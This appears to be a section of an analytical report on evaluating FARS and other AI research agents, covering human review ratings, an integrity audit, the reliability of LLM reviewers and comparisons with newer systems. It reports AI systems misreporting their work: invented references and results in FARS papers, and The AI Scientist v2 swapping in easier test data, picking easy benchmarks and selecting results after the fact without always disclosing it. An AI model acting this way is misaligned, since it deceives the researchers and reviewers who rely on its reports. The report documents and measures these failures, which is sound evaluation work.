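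The size of the common budget matters. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) limited three models, including GPT-4o, to simple software and 20 to 40 calls per task. These limits make the models easier to compare, but the scores do not show the most each could achieve. A small budget would put FARS at a similar disadvantage, so it would be best to test every system at both a low and a high budget.

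The proposals should come from a third party, such as researchers with no connection to any of the developers, and no system should have attempted them before. A system that fails to finish a paper should get the lowest grade. Data-to-Paper should either take part only where a suitable dataset exists or be left out. Before grading, the organisers should remove the systems' names and put all the papers into the same format.

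Each system should also try each proposal several times. Suppose FARS's lead varies between proposals with variance *v* and between repeat runs on the same proposal with variance *w*. With *n* proposals and *r* runs of each, the variance of the average lead is

*v*/*n* + *w*/(*nr*)

Extra proposals shrink both terms, while extra runs shrink only the second, so for a fixed number of papers it is better to add proposals and repeat only enough runs to estimate how much the results vary by luck. Repeat runs are feasible even for long projects. The AI company Prime Intellect carried out 153 autonomous runs with 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model, and some of these runs lasted up to eight days.

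Running five systems three times on each of 30 proposals would produce 450 papers. At $100 each, the papers would cost $45,000, about a quarter of the cost of FARS's first public run. At FARS's cost of $1,120 each, they would cost about $504,000.

Only Analemma can change FARS's underlying model, but outsiders could rerun the rivals on the same 15 proposals with a model from 2026. At the benchmark's prices this would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,300, though a newer model might be more expensive. If the rivals' grades rose close to FARS's, their old model would explain most of the gap. If their grades stayed near 1, FARS's design or budget would more likely explain its lead.

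## What did human reviewers think of FARS papers?

Human reviewers gave the average FARS paper 3.23 out of 10, slightly less than papers withdrawn from a leading conference. The ratings come from Analemma's volunteer review in spring 2026, which covered only FARS papers. They help show how good the FARS papers are, but not whether they are better than the rivals' papers.

### How Analemma organised the reviews

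Analemma advertised for volunteers on social media and received 583 applications. Tang and colleagues selected 88 people, mainly for their academic standing, their reviewing experience, and how well their research areas matched the papers. All had reviewed papers before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20. Most were PhD students, and the others included university staff and researchers in industry. Fifty-five of the 88 submitted reviews.

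The reviewers chose papers that suited their interests, and each paper could have at most three reviewers. Tang and colleagues discarded two invalid reviews, one of them about a paper that FARS had not written. That left 282 reviews of 140 papers. Of these papers, 47 had three reviews, 48 had two and 45 had one.

Reviewers used a form based on the 2026 one from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave each paper an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They also graded soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

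Analemma adapted ICLR's standards to the kind of paper FARS writes. It told reviewers not to mark papers down for being short or having an unusual structure. It also told them to count a result as a full contribution if a careful experiment refuted a well-motivated hypothesis. A high rating still required a clear, limited claim with enough evidence. These rules are reasonable for short papers, but they probably make the ratings somewhat more generous than ICLR's.

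### The ratings

| Overall rating | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 121 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 17.7% |
| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average rating across all reviews was 3.17, and the median was 2. The figure of 3.23 comes from averaging each paper's ratings first, so that a paper with three reviews counts the same as a paper with one.

Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* gives an average score of 4.21 for all papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Accepted papers averaged 5.39, rejected papers 3.96 and withdrawn papers 3.36. The comparison disadvantages FARS in one respect, because people usually submit only work they think could be accepted, while Analemma opened all of FARS's output to review.

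Conference authors can also reply to their reviewers, who may then raise their ratings. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that the average rating at ICLR 2025 rose from 4.78 to 5.15 during this stage. Tang and colleagues describe no such stage for FARS, but an equal rise would bring the average FARS paper's rating to 3.6, still below that of the average rejected paper.

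Sixteen FARS papers, or 11.4 percent, averaged 6. Many papers that ICLR accepts average less than 6, so the bar is high in that respect. However, 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or three reviews, two averaged 6, which required a 6 from every reviewer. If the 6s on these 95 papers had been assigned at random, one or two papers would still have received only 6s. The 11.4 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of FARS papers that a conference would accept.

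Papers with a single reviewer also got a 6 in 31 percent of their reviews, compared with 15 percent for other papers. It is unclear why, but one reviewer's opinion is a weak basis for a decision, partly because reviewers differ in what they value. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simplified model of peer review to estimate that nearly 16 percent of decisions would change if reviewers all weighed a paper's qualities in the same way.

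Among FARS papers with several reviewers, the highest and lowest ratings were the same for 28 percent, 2 points apart for 47 percent, and 4 or 6 points apart for 24 percent. This much disagreement is about normal. According to *DeepInstructor* (2026), 34 percent of pairs of ICLR reviewers gave the same rating, 46 percent were 2 points apart, and 20 percent were further apart.

A normal level of agreement between reviewers is still not very good. A FARS paper's highest and lowest ratings differed by 2.00 points on average, compared with about 2.35 if all 282 ratings were shuffled among the papers. The reviews are a decent guide to FARS's output as a whole, but much less reliable for picking out its best papers.

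### Contribution and evidence

FARS papers did best on presentation. The next table compares their average grades with those that Kargaran and colleagues report for ICLR 2024 and 2025.

| Papers | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.15 | 2.46 | 2.00 |
| ICLR, withdrawn | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| ICLR, rejected | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| ICLR, accepted as posters | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.67 |

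FARS papers were slightly better presented than withdrawn papers, but their research was less sound. No reviewer gave a FARS paper the top grade for contribution, and only one did for soundness.

The contribution grade was also the best predictor of the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.743, compared with 0.652 for soundness and 0.451 for presentation. Differences in the contribution grade therefore account for about 55 percent of the variation in ratings (0.743 squared). Kargaran and colleagues also found that contribution had the closest link to the rating, followed by soundness, so the volunteers seem to have judged FARS papers much as ICLR reviewers judge papers by people.

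Tang and colleagues infer that FARS's main problem is a lack of meaningful, well-supported contributions, more than poor writing. The low grades support this better than the correlations do, because the same reviewer gave both the contribution grade and the overall rating, and a reviewer who disliked a paper may have marked it down on everything.

The written comments show what reviewers wanted. Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort them into categories, so the exact percentages depend on that model's judgement. The most common complaints concerned the experiments, which drew criticism in 92.9 percent of all reviews and in every review that gave a 6. In particular:

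- 46.8 percent of reviews said that FARS had tested too few datasets or fields.
- 46.8 percent doubted that the results would hold in other settings.
- 31.9 percent said that ablations were missing.
- 30.1 percent criticised weak baselines.

Pal and Mueller found similar criticisms in automated reviews of the first 103 papers. Weak baselines and too little statistical checking were more common in the low-scoring papers.

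Some of these complaints arise because short papers contain fewer experiments. But the reviewers were told to allow for the papers' length, and Tang and colleagues concede that some papers lacked even the few well-chosen experiments a short paper needs.

Reviewers praised the motivation in 57.4 percent of reviews and some aspect of the method in 63.5 percent, although almost as many reviews criticised the method. Fewer reviews, 31.9 percent, praised novelty. The share was 54 percent among reviews that gave a 6 but only 21.5 percent among those that gave a 0 or a 2. Reviewers praised FARS for analysing its errors or failures in detail in 18.1 percent of reviews, which suggests that they gave it some credit for publishing negative results.

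### The integrity audit

Reviewers also had to check each paper's claims against its code, experiment logs and raw results, which ordinary peer reviewers rarely do. These checks matter more for AI-written papers because a language model can invent a reference or result that looks normal.

The audit covered eight types of problem. Reviewers were to report a violation only for deception or for claims that the artifacts contradicted. An invented reference counted, for example, but a misspelled author's name in a real reference did not.

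Reviewers reported a violation in 47 of the 282 reviews. These 47 reviews covered 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9 percent. Many other reviews described a problem without calling it a violation, as the following table shows. A review can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Of those, reviews reporting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
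| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or overconfident writing | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Invented or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |
| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

Some of these are serious, and FARS's own checks of its references and numbers evidently missed them. At a real conference, a single invented reference can get a paper rejected. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) states that it rejected every paper with confirmed invented references without finishing their review.

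Ten of the 23 reviews that gave a 0 reported a violation, compared with one of the 50 that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues conclude from this that violations are concentrated in FARS's weakest papers. That reasoning is partly circular, since a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally give a low rating. A paper could also have received a 6 because the reviewer did not check the code closely.

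Reviewers seldom reported violations in the same papers, which gives reason to doubt Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the audit "reliably" catches the problems that code can reveal. In 39 papers, at least one reviewer reported a violation. If reviewers had reported violations just as often but at random, the figure would have been about 42, and if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, it would have been around 23. Some reviewers probably missed real violations and others may have reported minor faults, so the true share of papers with a violation could be well above or below 27.9 percent.

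### FA0328 and two other well-rated papers

FA0328, the paper on sorting documents by attention, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, an average of 5.33. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) examined 300 papers from ICLR 2026 and found the same figure, 5.33, as the median rating of those accepted as posters. However, reviewers judged FA0328 by the adapted standards, which gave it an advantage.

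The reviewers praised FA0328 for testing a falsifiable claim and reporting clearly that the claim was wrong. They gave it an average of 2.67 each for presentation and contribution. Its soundness grade was 2.00, below even the FARS average.

A low soundness grade is reasonable because the experiment is narrow in scope, its settings were tuned on the test questions, and it covers only one way of correcting for a document's position. According to Tang, Hu and colleagues, FARS estimated the effect of position separately for each prompt. It assumed that most documents were irrelevant, set aside those with the most attention, and used the rest to estimate how much attention each position normally gets.

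If that estimate was poor, a better one might have closed more of the gap between one round of sorting and five. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular correction than against the general idea that position is the main problem. The evidence also comes almost entirely from YaRN, because a single ordinary round with LLaMA 2 already put the right document at position 164.86 on average, out of about 166, leaving little room for improvement.

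Two other papers, FA0029 and FA0064, also received 6, 6 and 4. FA0029 tests a change to a method for compressing language models, and its reviewers liked how openly it reported a modest accuracy gain that came with a drawback. FA0064 proposes a way to choose which layers of a model should have access to the whole text. One of its reviewers raised integrity concerns about the artifacts. Analemma still chose to submit FA0064 to a preprint server, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how they resolved the reviewer's concerns.

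### How independent were the reviewers?

Analemma chose the reviewers, wrote their instructions and analysed the results. Two of the 55 reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, work for Analemma and co-wrote its paper on FARS. Both are also listed as human authors on FA0328. Tang and colleagues do not say which papers the two reviewed, or whether FA0328 was one of them.

The average reviewer wrote about five reviews, so these two reviewers may have contributed around ten. Even if they had added 3 points to each of their ratings, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.1. Their ratings could have made a much bigger difference to an individual paper, especially one with no other reviewer.

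Letting volunteers choose their papers could have biased the results in either direction. Reviewers may be kinder to papers on topics they enjoy, but they also know the earlier work better and may be harder to impress. The 26 papers without a review might have been less appealing than the rest, which would make the published average slightly too high.

The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers. Knowing who wrote a paper can affect its rating, though the effect seems small for human authors. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR papers that were public before review with papers that were not. In both groups, papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings. The gap between the most and least prestigious institutions was slightly larger, by at most about 0.19 points, when reviewers could find out who the authors were.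 Prejudice for or against AI could be stronger, and Analemma did not test for it.

Reviewers disclosed using a language model in 210 of the reviews (74.5 percent), mostly to polish the wording or summarise. Summarising is the more worrying use, because a reviewer who relies on a model's summary may repeat its mistakes. AI use is common in reviewing elsewhere too. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports an analysis of the 2026 conference by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) adds that Pangram found signs of AI use in more than half of the reviews. Pangram's figures are a detector's estimates, while Analemma required its reviewers to disclose their use, so the rates are hard to compare.

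The best reason to trust the study is that its results are bad for Analemma. A company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish an average rating of 3.17 out of 10 and report violations in more than a quarter of the papers. Any bias in favour of FARS would have raised the ratings, which makes the low ones more convincing but casts doubt on the few high ones.

Analemma also released the reviews, except for six whose authors objected. None of the six concerns the benchmark's 15 papers, so outsiders can compare the human ratings of those papers with their synthesis scores, though Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not. Their language models' grades did match the human reviews in one broad respect, with FARS scoring higher for clarity than for originality, rigour or significance.

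## How far can LLM reviewers be trusted?

The closest evidence comes from FARS papers that both software and people have graded. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, gave 165 of them an average of 5.00 out of 10, while human reviewers gave 140 of them an average of 3.23. Tang and colleagues, who published both figures, use the automated scores to rank systems but warn against reading them as a probability of acceptance.

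Subtracting 1.77 points from the tool's scores would not make them match human scores. The tool gave only 1.8 percent of FARS papers a 6 or higher, while 11.4 percent averaged 6 with human reviewers, though most of those papers had only one reviewer. It also seems to have scored FARS's rivals lower than people did. In the CycleResearcher study, human experts gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 4.8 and The AI Scientist's papers 3.6. The Stanford tool gave CycleResearcher 2.78 and The AI Scientist v1 2.29.

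The experts and the tool may have graded different papers, and the tool's low score for CycleResearcher may be fairer than the experts' because the system invents its results. But if the tool overrates FARS and underrates its rivals, its scores overstate FARS's lead of more than two points.

### How the Stanford tool works

Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, explain that they built the tool to give researchers faster feedback than peer review, after talking to a student whose paper had met with six rejections in three years. It works as follows:

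1. The tool converts the paper to plain text and checks that it is an academic paper.
2. A language model writes search queries about the paper's benchmarks, its problem and its techniques, and the tool looks for related preprints.
3. The tool selects the most relevant ones. For each, it uses the abstract or writes a summary of the full text.
4. The language model writes a review based on the paper and these summaries.

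The language model does not choose the overall score. It grades the paper on seven dimensions: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, the soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper relates to earlier work. A formula then combines the seven grades:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*₇*d*₇

Each *d* is a grade and each *b* is a fixed weight. Jiang and Ng chose the weights that brought the scores closest to those of the human reviewers on 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025. They then tested the formula on another 147 submissions.

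In that test, the tool's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng conclude that the tool is "approaching human-level performance", which is fair if "human" means one reviewer, but conferences use several.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a paper's true rating is the average that a very large number of reviewers would give it, and that reviewers make independent errors. If the correlation between two reviewers is *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a correlation with the true rating of

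√[*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)]

With *r* = 0.41, this comes to 0.64 for one human reviewer and 0.82 for three. The tool's figure is 0.42 / 0.64 = 0.66, so it is about as good as one human reviewer and clearly worse than a panel of three. Running the tool three times would probably help much less than adding two human reviewers, because the tool would repeat many of its errors.

Jiang and Ng also found that the tool rated an accepted paper above a rejected one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a single human reviewer. The human reviewer had an advantage because the conference had used that person's score in its decision.

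None of this shows how well the tool grades papers by AI scientists, because Jiang and Ng tested it on ordinary conference submissions. Tang and colleagues compare only the average scores from the tool and the human reviewers, though they could also have checked whether the two ranked individual FARS papers in a similar order.

### The comparison with ICLR averages

Press reports have compared FARS's automated score from the Stanford tool with the average scores human reviewers gave at ICLR 2026, which were 4.21 for all submissions and 5.39 for accepted papers. This makes the average FARS paper look better than the average submission, but the scores come from different kinds of reviewers.

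The proper comparison is between human scores, which put FARS about a point below the average submission. The alternative would be to compare scores from the Stanford tool, but Tang and colleagues don't report running it on a sample of ICLR 2026 papers.

The tool's weights come from ICLR 2025, when the average rating was 4.78 before authors replied to their reviewers and 5.15 afterwards. Its score of 5.00 therefore places the average FARS paper roughly level with the average 2025 submission. Relative to ordinary submissions, the tool and the human reviewers disagree by about one point instead of 1.77.

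That is still a large disagreement, and the human reviewers had instructions to make allowances for FARS's short papers. Their access to the code and logs may explain part of the disagreement.

### Predicting acceptance decisions

The AI Scientist has its own automated reviewer, which follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. A language model writes five reviews of a paper, then takes the role of a senior committee member and decides whether to accept it.

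Clune and his co-authors compared these decisions with ICLR's own. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes might have been in the model's training data, and a second set from 2025, whose outcomes could not have been. Their human baseline was a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything therefore scores 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, even though conferences reject most papers.

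| Reviewer | Good papers wrongly rejected | Weak papers wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 2017–2024 papers | 17% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated, 2025 papers | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

"Good" and "weak" here mean only that the conference accepted or rejected the paper. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer matched the human committees' balanced accuracy but made the opposite mistakes. It accepted about half of the papers the conference had rejected, whereas the human committees rejected about half of the papers another committee had accepted.

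Accepting weak papers is the more serious mistake when judging AI scientists, because most of their papers are weak. Suppose that ten of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 55 papers, including eight of the good ones, while the human committee would accept about 20, including five of the good ones. Acceptance by the automated reviewer is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance by the committee, even though the two have the same balanced accuracy.

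The automated reviewer agreed with the conference's decisions on 65 percent of the older papers, the same rate it would have achieved by rejecting all of them. On the 2025 papers it agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent if it had rejected them all.

Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so they set a low standard for LLM reviewers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer ranked them in the same order only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. True agreement is probably somewhat higher, because the two papers usually had different reviewers.

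Experts agree more often on whether a criticism is correct than on whether it matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. When two scientists assessed the same comment, they agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time but on its significance only 60 percent. This makes it easier to test whether an LLM reviewer's criticisms are correct than whether they are significant.

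### What the text leaves out

A well-written paper can misreport how its experiment was done. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task where systems had to find the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, so that the underlying models could not have seen the answer in training.

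- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** Luo and his co-authors offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see a supposed record score for each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 percent when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.
- **Data leakage.** This means letting test data influence training. The researchers gave some of the test questions wrong answers, so that an honest method could score no more than about 70 or 80 percent. Neither system cheated by looking at the answers. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent, because it had replaced the test data with an easier or smaller set. The papers did not always disclose this.
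- **Misusing metrics.** Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering of two measures on purpose. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which one the instructions listed first.
- **Selecting results after the fact.** The researchers gave each system five experiments to choose from. They then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but afterwards it did so 49 percent of the time.

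Luo and his co-authors then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these problems. For each problem, it examined 200 projects, half of which had it, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Problem | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with the logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
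| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless to LLM reviewers looking for faults. This is partly because of how Luo and colleagues built the test. Examples of data leakage and misused metrics were rare, so they had to create some by editing finished projects. For data leakage, they describe changing the code and logs, which might leave no trace in the paper. A stronger model might spot more contradictions in a paper, but it can't find a fault that the paper doesn't reveal.

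Even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects. If 28 of 100 papers had a problem, it would flag about 44, roughly half of them sound. Its flags could help people choose which papers to check, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a paper was dishonest.

Human reviewers who see only the text have the same difficulty, as with the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. Analemma's reviewers, who had the artifacts, reported integrity violations in many FARS papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't mention giving their LLM reviewers any code or logs, so the LLMs probably had little chance of noticing similar problems in any of the five systems' papers.

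### Confident wording

LLM reviewers also respond to how a paper is written. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected. It rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in cautious language, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six language models then rated both versions from 1 to 10.

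| Reviewer | Average, confident | Average, cautious | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |

All six models preferred the confident version. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8 percent only in the cautious one. Rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers made no clear difference to the scores.

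The bias is mainly against caution. All six models rated the cautious version below the original paper, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 rated the confident version significantly above it. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and some reviewers may reasonably have taken so much hedging as a sign of weaker evidence. Still, a system that states its doubts openly could score lower than one that does not.

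The choice of reviewer had a much larger effect than the wording. The average score for the same confident papers ranged from 3.6 with GPT-5.5 to 8.0 with Qwen3 VL. A score of 5 from a language model therefore means very little until the same model has graded papers of known quality.

A model's scores also vary when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times each, scores typically varied around a paper's average by about half a point for four of the models, but by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The August benchmark has only one overall grade per paper from each model, which is another reason not to read much into differences between individual FARS papers.

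LLM reviewers are often generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that the language models it tested gave systematically higher ratings than people. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 94% of Llama's reviews, 42% of Qwen's and 32% of GPT's (50 reviews each), compared with 23% of 192 reviews by people.

LLM reviewers may also use too little of the rating scale. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites analyses of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which fully machine-written reviews gave ratings too close together to separate good papers from bad. GPT-5.4's grades in the August benchmark fit this pattern, since 84 percent of them were 2s.

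### Preference for machine-written papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 ICLR papers written by people and had language models write papers on the same topics. The machine-written papers contained predicted results, because running real experiments would have taken too long. An automated reviewer based on the model DeepSeek-R1 then graded both groups.

The machine-written papers won 66 percent of the comparisons and lost 26 percent, with the rest tied. The reviewer accepted 78 percent of the machine-written papers but only 49 percent of the human ones. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers. An LLM reviewer can therefore prefer a paper with made-up results to a real study on the same topic.

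People who compared 15 of the pairs disagreed with the automated reviewer, preferring the human paper 57 percent of the time and the machine-written one 33 percent. Li and colleagues had picked the pairs with the largest differences in score, where the automated reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake, so this check probably exaggerates the usual disagreement.

Style seems to partly explain the preference. When a language model polished 40 percent of the text in the human papers without changing the content, their average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94, closing about half of the gap with the machine-written papers. Length does not explain the preference, because the machine-written papers were shorter.

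If LLM reviewers generally prefer machine-written text, that would not favour FARS over its rivals, since AI systems wrote all 75 papers in the August benchmark. It would bias a comparison between FARS and human researchers.

But reviewers' preferences for particular models could affect the benchmark. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour text from their own family. Ravideshik and Kejriwal list OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind the rivals' papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only reviewer to grade most of those papers above the minimum. This could be a coincidence, and GPT-5.4 still ranked FARS first. Outsiders don't know which models FARS uses, so they can't check whether Gemini or Claude had a similar reason to favour it.

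### Speed, cost and consistency

The best argument for LLM reviewers is that they make large comparisons possible. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report that their three models took 15 to 30 minutes per paper. At that rate, reviewing all 75 papers one at a time would take 19 to 38 hours. Analemma's 55 volunteers needed about three weeks to produce a similar number of reviews.

Adding several automated reviews to each paper would also hardly increase the number of tokens FARS processes. An automated review in the study by Li and colleagues used about 200,000 input tokens, and FARS processed about 650 times as many for each paper it produced.

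LLM reviewers can also be more consistent than people. In the NeurIPS experiments, two human committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of papers in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021. *APRES* (2026) made a similar comparison between language models and found less disagreement, especially between models from the same company, though those models may also share faults.

LLM reviewers can rank papers usefully when the papers differ widely in quality. Li and colleagues tested their reviewer on 100 ICLR papers that people had rated either clearly low or clearly high. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50, and it correctly predicted 74 percent of the acceptance decisions. This is much better than chance, but the reviewer still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong on papers that should have been easy to separate.

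Averaging over many papers reduces such random errors, but it does not remove a bias that affects all the papers from one system, such as a reviewer's tendency to score confident writing higher.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

LLM reviewers are good enough to rank AI scientists when the systems are far apart in quality. With either Gemini or Claude as the reviewer, FARS led the next-best system by at least 1.4 points on a scale of 1 to 5, or 35 percent of the range. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, confident wording changed a model's average score by at most 0.8 points on a scale of 1 to 10, or 9 percent of the range. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain FARS's lead. The correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores adds little reassurance, since the two models could share a bias.

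LLM reviewers could also screen papers for human reviewers. Used as a filter, the AI Scientist's reviewer would remove nearly half of the weak papers and wrongly reject only 17 percent of the good ones. People could then concentrate on the remaining papers, with the code and logs in front of them. These rates come from conference submissions, however, so anyone using such a filter on papers by AI scientists should have people check a sample of the rejected papers.

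Feedback is a safer use because the author or reviewer can ignore bad advice. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) describes a trial in which a language model commented on 18,946 randomly chosen human reviews. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Li and colleagues also had a language model revise machine-written papers in response to automated reviews. People who checked the revisions found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that editing could fix.

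The evidence does not support using an automated score to claim that a paper would pass peer review, to compare AI scientists with human researchers, to certify that results are genuine, or to choose between systems with similar scores.

The riskiest use is letting an AI scientist revise its papers to raise their automated scores. *AppliedScientist* (2026) points out that a stronger system does not make this process reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. For example, CycleResearcher's own reviewer model rated the system's papers far higher than human experts did.

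## How does FARS compare with newer systems and harder tests?

FARS's lead shrinks against newer systems, and at least two of them outscore it with the same automated reviewer. In two harder tests, where scientists set the questions and the standards, no AI system produced a paper that met those standards. Nobody has run FARS on either test.

### Analemma's comparison

Tang and colleagues scored 165 FARS papers alongside papers released by the developers of six other systems. They used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which receives a paper's text but not its code or logs. Three of the six systems were also in the August benchmark. Of the others, DeepScientist dates from 2025 and tries to improve on published human methods in three set tasks. AutoResearchClaw and ScientistOne appeared in May 2026, after FARS's public run.

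| System | Papers scored | Average (0 to 10) | FARS's lead in points | FARS's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | 71 | 2.29 | 2.71 | 2.2 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.1 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 1.8 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 | 3.19 | 1.81 | 1.6 |
| ScientistOne | 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| DeepScientist | 3 | 4.13 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| FARS | 165 | 5.00 | – | – |

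FARS scored about twice as high as both versions of The AI Scientist, much as it did in August, but only 1.2 times as high as DeepScientist. These ratios depend on where the scale starts, as they did in the benchmark, but FARS's lead in points is also smaller over DeepScientist than over The AI Scientist.

Tang and colleagues also put FARS about 2.3 points ahead of "the field", meaning the average of all 110 papers by other systems. However, 71 of those papers are by The AI Scientist v1, the oldest and lowest-scoring of the six systems. Without them, the average rises from 2.74 to 3.55 and FARS's lead falls to 1.45 points.

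Some of these averages come from only three papers, the systems worked on different problems, and their developers had different rules for releasing papers. FARS also has no lead when only human scores are compared. Its papers averaged 3.23 from human reviewers, while the human experts in the CycleResearcher study gave higher averages to both that system's best papers and The AI Scientist's papers. Tang and colleagues instead compare FARS's human average with the automated scores of older systems, and find it reassuring that it is higher than most of them.

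Analemma was also rating its own product, but other teams that used the same tool got similar scores. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 102 FARS papers at an average of 5.06. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.5 for The AI Scientist v2, 2.8 for CycleResearcher, and 4.1 for both DeepScientist and ScientistOne. The only clear difference is for AutoResearchClaw, which scored 3.7 on four papers, compared with 3.19 on seven in Analemma's benchmark. Analemma therefore seems to have reported the scores fairly.

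### Ordinary coding agents

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University tested how well general-purpose coding agents could do research without an elaborate system like FARS around them. They used Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, which are programs that let a language model write and run software. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives the agent a computer science topic and short guidelines for each stage of the research. The agent then chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 topics.

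| System | Stanford score | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts code or results | Invented or incorrect references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| FARS | 5.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code scored 0.39 points higher than FARS, and Codex came close to FARS's score. Their papers cost about $9 each, while FARS's cost more than 100 times as much. Claude Code also scored 6 or higher on 21 percent of its papers, compared with 1 percent for FARS.

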